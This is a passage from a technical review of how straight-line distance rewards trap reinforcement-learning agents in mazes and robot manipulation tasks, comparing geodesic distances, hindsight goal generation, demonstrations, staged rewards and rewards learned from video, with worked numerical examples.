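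### When the reward follows the free path

A maze with a dense reward may contain no trap either. Ortiz and colleagues base the ant's reward on the length of its shortest path to the goal (the geodesic distance), so the reward keeps rising as the ant walks around an obstacle, and the distance no longer misleads it. They train an agent on this reward for 2 million steps, using exact information about its body and position, and record its runs at different stages of training. Other agents learn from these recordings, mostly from images whose floor and wall textures vary. These agents' scores measure how well an agent can learn from images and copy a competent walker.

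The small ant mazes in *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning* (2022) instead reward the ant for moving closer to the goal. The agent trains on nine mazes and then faces four new ones, so the scores mainly measure whether skills from one maze help in another. A reader can't tell whether they are also evidence about dead ends without knowing how far each route leads away from its goal and whether the ant loses reward when it retreats.

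### Recent scores

The strongest recent results come from agents that receive no distance reward. The agents in *Survival Reinforcement Learning* spent about 800 of 1,000 steps at the goal, more than the 64-layer contrastive agents of 2025. Because the ant needs time to reach the goal, spending 800 steps there means that it finds the route and also walks quickly and reliably.

| Task | Result | What it mainly tests |
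|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze, straight-line reward, goals everywhere | HIRO (2018): 99% success | Walking, and a trap softened by practice goals |
| U-shaped maze, straight-line reward, far goals only | Sibling Rivalry (2019): goal found in 5 of 5 training runs; plain distance reward: 0 of 5 | Escaping a distance trap |
| Ant Push, straight-line reward, fixed goal | HIRO (2018): 92% success | Escaping a distance trap and moving an object |
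| U4 to Hardest mazes, no distance reward | *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026): about 800 of 1,000 steps at the goal | Exploration, route-finding and fast walking |
| D4RL and *OGBench*, recorded runs | Still in use in 2025 and 2026 | Stitching, route-finding and walking |

The results most relevant to distance traps are from 2018 and 2019, and the higher scores since then come from different tasks. The recent agents may well be better at getting round walls, since the deepest networks learned values that followed the route to the goal, where shallow ones followed the straight line. But these agents were trained without the deceptive distance reward, and at least in the standard U-shaped maze they also practised on nearer goals. Training them on only the far goals that Trott and colleagues used, once without a distance reward and once with one, would show whether they still need the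 nearer goals and whether the distance reward would trap them.

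## Does the trap carry over to robot arms?

Robot arms get stuck in the same way, even without a maze. In a manipulation task, the designer often rewards the arm for reducing two distances at once, from the gripper to the object and from the object to its target. A wall can make either distance misleading, and so can the object if the gripper reaches it on the wrong side.

### Pushing from the wrong side

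Suppose that, seen from above, a gripper small enough to treat as a point is at (0, 0). A square block with sides of length 1 is centred at (2, 0), and the arm has to push it to (1, 0). The reward after every step is the negative sum of the distance from the gripper to the block's centre and the distance from the block's centre to its goal.

| Gripper | Block | Gripper to block | Block to goal | Reward |
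|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), start | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| (1.5, 0), near face | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| (1.6, 0), after a push of 0.1 | (2.1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| (1.5, 0.5), corner | (2, 0) | 0.71 | 1 | −1.71 |
| (2, 0.5), middle of the side | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| (2.5, 0.5), second corner | (2, 0) | 0.71 | 1 | −1.71 |
| (2.5, 0), far face | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| (1.5, 0), after pushing from the far face | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

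The reward rises until the gripper reaches the near face, where pushing moves the block away from its goal. To reach the far face, the gripper has to pass a corner, which lowers the reward by 0.21. It then reaches the middle of the side, which is a second trap of the same depth. Lifting the gripper over the block doesn't avoid the loss if the block is a cube, because the middle of an upper edge is also 0.71 from the centre.

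The total reward is nevertheless higher for going round the block and pushing it to its goal than for going straight to the near face and waiting there, except in very short episodes. If the gripper moves half a unit per step, it can go round and finish the push in nine steps. After ten steps, without discounting, going round has earned −14.4 in total and waiting has earned −16.5. An arm that stays at the near face has therefore failed to learn the better behaviour, rather than exploited a fault in the reward formula.

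A map of the obstacles wouldn't remove this trap. Nothing stands between the block and its goal, so the block's geodesic distance to the goal is 1, the same as the straight-line distance, and at the near face the gripper is already touching the block. To remove the trap, the designer would have to know which face the arm should push and measure the gripper's path to that face. This path is 2 units long from the near face and gets shorter with every step round the block. Temporal distance also shrinks along the way, since the arm needs six more steps from the near face and five from the corner.

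The designer could also drop the gripper's distance from the reward and keep only the block's. The gripper would then lose no reward by passing the corner, but it would have no guidance before it touched the block. It would probably touch the near face first and lose reward for pushing, so it might learn to leave the block alone.

### Barriers, sockets and clutter

If a barrier stands between an object and its target, a robot arm faces the same problem as a robot in a maze. The arm pushes the object up to the barrier and then has to move it away from the target to get it around.

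Inserting a peg into a raised socket can be a deeper trap. Suppose the hole is 4 cm deep, the goal is at the bottom, and the peg's tip is touching the base of the socket's wall from outside, 1.5 cm from the goal. To get in, the tip has to rise over the rim, whose outer edge is 4.3 cm from the goal.

The reward is less misleading for a hole in a flat plate, because sliding towards the opening does bring the tip closer to the bottom of the hole, but only slightly. At 1 cm beside a hole 4 cm deep, the tip is 4.12 cm from the bottom, so sliding to the opening shortens the distance by only 0.12 cm. Pressing down also increases the friction the arm has to overcome.

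Clutter can block a grasp in a similar way. If cans surround a mug, a reward based on straight-line distance leads the gripper into the cans. Geodesic distance doesn't help at first either, because there is no free path to the mug until the arm moves a can.

### Distance rewards in pushing, sliding and lifting

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested distance rewards on the three simulated arm tasks that their agents had learned from a sparse reward with hindsight relabelling. The rewards had the form

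r = λ|g − s|ᵖ − |g − s′|ᵖ

Here g is the target, and s and s′ are the object's positions before and after the action. With λ = 0, the arm receives a penalty at every step equal to the remaining distance raised to the power p. With λ = 1 and p = 1, this is the progress reward.

None of these rewards worked with DDPG, with or without hindsight relabelling. Even the best, −|g − s′|², failed on all three tasks. Training still failed after the researchers rescaled the distances, capped large ones, and added a term for moving the gripper towards the object, which makes the reward resemble the one in the block example.

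They suggest two reasons. First, the reward depends on distance, while success depends only on whether the object ends within a set radius of the target (7 cm for pushing and lifting, 20 cm for sliding). Second, the reward penalises moving the object the wrong way, which can discourage exploration. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

A numerical example illustrates the second reason. Suppose a box is 15 cm from its target and an untrained arm pushes it 5 cm in a random direction. The squared distance is 225 cm² before the push and averages 250 cm² after it, so an arm that can't yet control the box gets more reward on average by leaving it where it is. The agents that gave up switching pixels in the experiments of Trott and colleagues had the same problem.

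This experiment is good evidence that a distance reward can do worse than a sparse one, since the tasks and learning algorithms were the same. It is weaker evidence for the wrong-side trap, because the agent reportedly failed by avoiding the box rather than by pressing on the wrong face. The result may also depend on DDPG, since max-reward learning later solved similar pushing and sliding tasks using only the straight-line distance.

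### Choosing practice goals around a wall

A misleading distance can trap an arm even if it never enters the reward. Ren, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation*, kept the sparse reward and used distance only to choose practice goals. Their method, HGG, looks through places the object has already reached and favours those with a low value of

|g* − g| − V(s₀, g)/L

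Here g* is the real target, g is the candidate, V is the policy's estimated value for reaching g from the start s₀, and L is a constant. The first term favours candidates close to the target, and the second favours those the arm can already reach reliably. HGG takes at most one goal from each stored run, so the practice goals stay varied.

Ren and colleagues tested this with a fixed wall on the table. The object started 15 cm in front of the wall's line, its target was 15 cm behind it, and the wall's open end was up to 15 cm to one side. If the object and target are both 10 cm to the side of that end, the object is 15 cm from its target when it reaches the wall and 18 cm away when it reaches the end. Ignoring its width, the object therefore has to move only 3 cm farther from its target to get around the wall.

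Over ten training runs, the arm needed considerably fewer attempts to learn when distance to the goal was measured along a hand-drawn route round the wall instead of in a straight line.

*Complex Robotic Manipulation via Graph-Based Hindsight Goal Generation* (Bing, Huang and colleagues, 2020) automates the path measurement. Before training, the method covers the space the object can reach with a grid of points, leaves out points inside obstacles, and links each remaining point to its neighbours (at most 26 in three dimensions). Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the shortest route between every pair of points. The grid spacing has to be smaller than the thinnest obstacle, or a link could pass through that obstacle.

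The table compares this method, G-HGG, with HGG and ordinary hindsight relabelling, over five training runs each.

| Simulated task | Hindsight relabelling | HGG, straight-line distance | G-HGG, graph distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube round a labyrinth | No success in 400 iterations | No success in 400 iterations | 80% after 170 iterations, over 90% after 300 |
| Lift a cube over an obstacle | Failed | Learned, with large differences between runs | Learned faster |
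| Lift a cube, no obstacle | Failed | Slightly better than G-HGG | Close to HGG |

G-HGG passed 90% success in the labyrinth after about 15,000 episodes, with 50 episodes per iteration. In a fourth task, where the arm had to throw a cube into one of eight boxes, G-HGG did better than HGG, but neither exceeded 60%.

In the labyrinth, HGG repeatedly chose practice goals beside the obstacle because these were closest to the target in a straight line. The arm kept pushing the cube against the obstacle and never reached a place from which HGG could have chosen a better goal. Bing and colleagues changed only the distance measure, so the straight-line distance clearly caused the failure. However, the reward was sparse throughout, so the experiment didn't compare two distance rewards.

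The graph replaces each convex obstacle with the smallest enclosing box whose sides follow the grid, and this box may cover a gap the object could pass through. For example, a thin wall 1 metre long at 45 degrees to the grid becomes a box about 0.7 metres wide. The graph also describes only where the object can go, not whether the gripper can get behind it to push it, so the arm has to learn that from its own attempts.

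### Demonstrations instead of a distance reward

In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) observed the trap directly in an insertion task. In their first experiments, DDPG with a simple distance reward quickly moved the plug to the outside of the socket and never explored near the opening. They give no failure rate, so it is unclear how often this happened.

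To avoid the trap, the researchers demonstrated how to insert the plug. A person guided a real seven-joint Sawyer arm by hand while a simulated arm copied its movements. The researchers stored 100 of these demonstrations per task, which took 10 to 15 minutes to collect. During training, DDPG learned from the demonstrations and its own runs, with a reward of 10 for inserting the plug and 0 otherwise.

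The four simulated tasks involved a rigid peg, a computer drive, a flexible clip and a cable. With demonstrations, the arm learned nearly as well from the sparse reward as from a carefully tuned distance reward, and it usually needed only a quarter to half as many steps as the human demonstrator. Copying the demonstrations without trial and error worked poorly in every task. One demonstration was enough for the arm to learn the simulated clip task.

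A real arm also learned the clip task faster with demonstrations and a sparse reward than with the tuned distance reward and no demonstrations, though this result comes from only two runs. *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position* (2018) later applied a demonstration-based method to real insertion tasks with varying socket positions, including one with a peg that had 0.5 mm of clearance.

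Demonstrations also help on tasks without a socket. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) combined them with a sparse reward on the pushing, sliding and lifting tasks of Andrychowicz and colleagues. The method clearly outperformed the alternatives, including hindsight relabelling, which always failed on one of the tasks.

### Do staged rewards already solve the problem?

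Many designers would object that they can divide the task into stages and write a reward for each, instead of rewarding a single straight-line distance. Vecerik and colleagues did this in their tuned reward, which first guides the plug to the socket's opening and then down to the goal. With this reward, DDPG solved all four simulated tasks even without demonstrations, so the objection has good support.

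However, each stage can also contain a trap. In the block example, a designer might first reward the gripper for getting closer to the middle of the far face, at (2.5, 0). The straight-line distance to this point is 1 at the near face and 1.12 at the corner, so the gripper can still get stuck at the near face. An additional target at (2.6, 1) would lead it round the block without any loss of reward. But this target suits a gripper that starts on the left, and the designer may need a different one if the start or the goal changes.

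The change from one stage to the next can also be a trap. Suppose the reward is minus the arm's distance to the far face in the first stage, and minus the block's distance to its goal in the second. The reward is almost 0 just before contact and falls to −1 on contact, so it favors stopping short. Vecerik and colleagues avoid this by adding the full length of the second stage to the distance in the first, so that the reward rises throughout a correct insertion.

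Their rule for changing stages shows how much tuning this takes. The second stage begins once the plug is closer to the goal than the opening is. In the raised socket described above, the opening is 4 cm from the goal, but the plug's tip can be 1.5 cm from the goal while still outside the wall. With equal weights for all directions, this plug would count as partly inserted and earn more than one that is halfway in. If sideways errors count three times as much, the same tip is 4.5 cm away by the weighted measure, so the plug stays in the first stage, where rising towards the opening increases its reward.

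Vecerik and colleagues report that they had to tune these weights very carefully and balance the two stages against each other. A staged reward can therefore remove the trap, but only if the designer knows where it is and checks each stage for new traps.

### Learning a progress reward from video

A more recent approach is to learn the stages from videos of successful attempts. A video of an expert contains the whole route, unlike the runs of an agent stuck in a trap.

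Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, train a network to estimate how much time separates two frames of such a video. For frames u and v in a video of T frames, the correct answer is

(v − u)/(T − 1)

Time is measured as a fraction of the video's length, so the first and last frames are 1 apart, and neighbouring frames in a 101-frame video are 0.01 apart. Training also includes pairs in reverse order, for which the correct answer is negative. Pairs that are close together appear more often, because the network will later have to estimate the time covered by single steps. The arm's reward is then the estimated time between its previous camera image and its current one, plus a reward for success.

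If an expert takes nine steps to go round the block and push it to its goal, each step is worth 1/9 in the expert's own video, including the steps to the two corners, which lower part of the hand-written reward. The designer doesn't have to specify the far face or any target on the way there.

TimeRewarder learned from 100 videos for each of ten simulated tasks in Meta-World, a standard collection of manipulation tasks. Over eight training runs per task, the arm learned to succeed nearly every time on nine of the ten within 200,000 steps. It also outperformed an arm trained with Meta-World's hand-written distance rewards on nine tasks. Liu and colleagues think those rewards give too little guidance before the gripper touches the object.

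Training on reversed pairs mattered most where grasps often fail. Without them, performance dropped sharply in two tasks, one with a basketball and one where the arm pushes with a stick, because the network scored failed grasps as partial success. In three tasks, 20 videos of people replaced most of the simulated videos. Combining these 20 with one simulated video worked much better than using either source alone.

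In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) estimate progress from all the images so far and a written instruction. The correct value for frame t of a T-frame video is t/T, or 0 if the video doesn't match the instruction. To create examples of failure, they play part of a successful video and then run it backwards. A video of an arm picking up a cup then looks as if the arm drops it, and the correct value falls during the reversed part.

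They used about five demonstrations for each training task, along with about 356,000 recordings from other robots. In simulation, the arm then practised eight new tasks without demonstrations. After 100,000 steps, its typical success rate was 79%, about twice that of the best competing reward model. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%, compared with a rise from 8% to 10% using the competing model.

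TimeRewarder rewards the change in progress, while ReWiND rewards the level of progress at every step and ends the episode on success. Under ReWiND, an arm that hovers at a progress of 0.9 for 50 steps would receive a total reward of 45 without discounting, so the bonus for success has to be large enough to make finishing more rewarding than hovering.

### Scoring a necessary retreat

Some tasks require the arm to retrace its path. Liu and colleagues describe an arm that reaches for a drawer, places an object, and withdraws its hand. The camera image is the same when the hand arrives as when it withdraws, but four steps remain on arrival and one on withdrawal. A network given only single images will estimate the average, 2.5 steps. The table shows what the arm receives if it is rewarded for each reduction in the estimate.

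| Moment | Steps really left | Estimated steps left | Correct reward | Reward from the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | – | – |
| Hand arrives at the drawer | 4 | 2.5 | +1 | +2.5 |
| Next step | 3 | 3 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Next step | 2 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Hand withdraws | 1 | 2.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Finished | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2.5 |

The arm loses reward for withdrawing, although it has to withdraw to finish the task. It also loses reward for continuing after it first reaches the drawer, so it may learn to stop there. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles with frequent back-and-forth movements, and suggest giving the network several recent images instead of one. ReWiND's network already receives the earlier images, so it could in principle distinguish the first visit to the drawer from the second.

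The usual test of a progress model can miss this fault. It checks whether estimated progress rises in the right order through a successful video, and scores the result by rank correlation, where 1 is perfect. In the drawer example, the correlation is still 0.81, although two of the five steps have the wrong sign. ReWiND's model scored 0.79 on videos of unfamiliar tasks, so it could be making similar errors.

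Backing out of a mistake may be harder to score, because expert videos seldom show mistakes. An arm that has pressed a peg against the outside of a socket has to lift it again, which looks like lowering the peg in reverse. Both methods train their networks to treat reversed movement as lost progress. That is correct for a dropped cup but wrong for the peg, because lifting it is the quickest way to succeed. This is an inference from the training methods, and the published success rates don't separate out runs in which the arm had to back out.

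Zhang and colleagues report a related failure on their real robot. Practice with ReWiND didn't help a policy that began by confidently doing the wrong task. They attribute this to a training rule that keeps the new policy close to the old one and to the time it takes to unlearn a habit, so a better reward might not have been enough.

The block example could serve as a simple test of the reward itself. A researcher could train a progress model on videos of an expert who always goes round the block, then place the gripper at the block's near face and move it to the corner. This move reduces the remaining steps from six to five, so the model should give it a positive reward.
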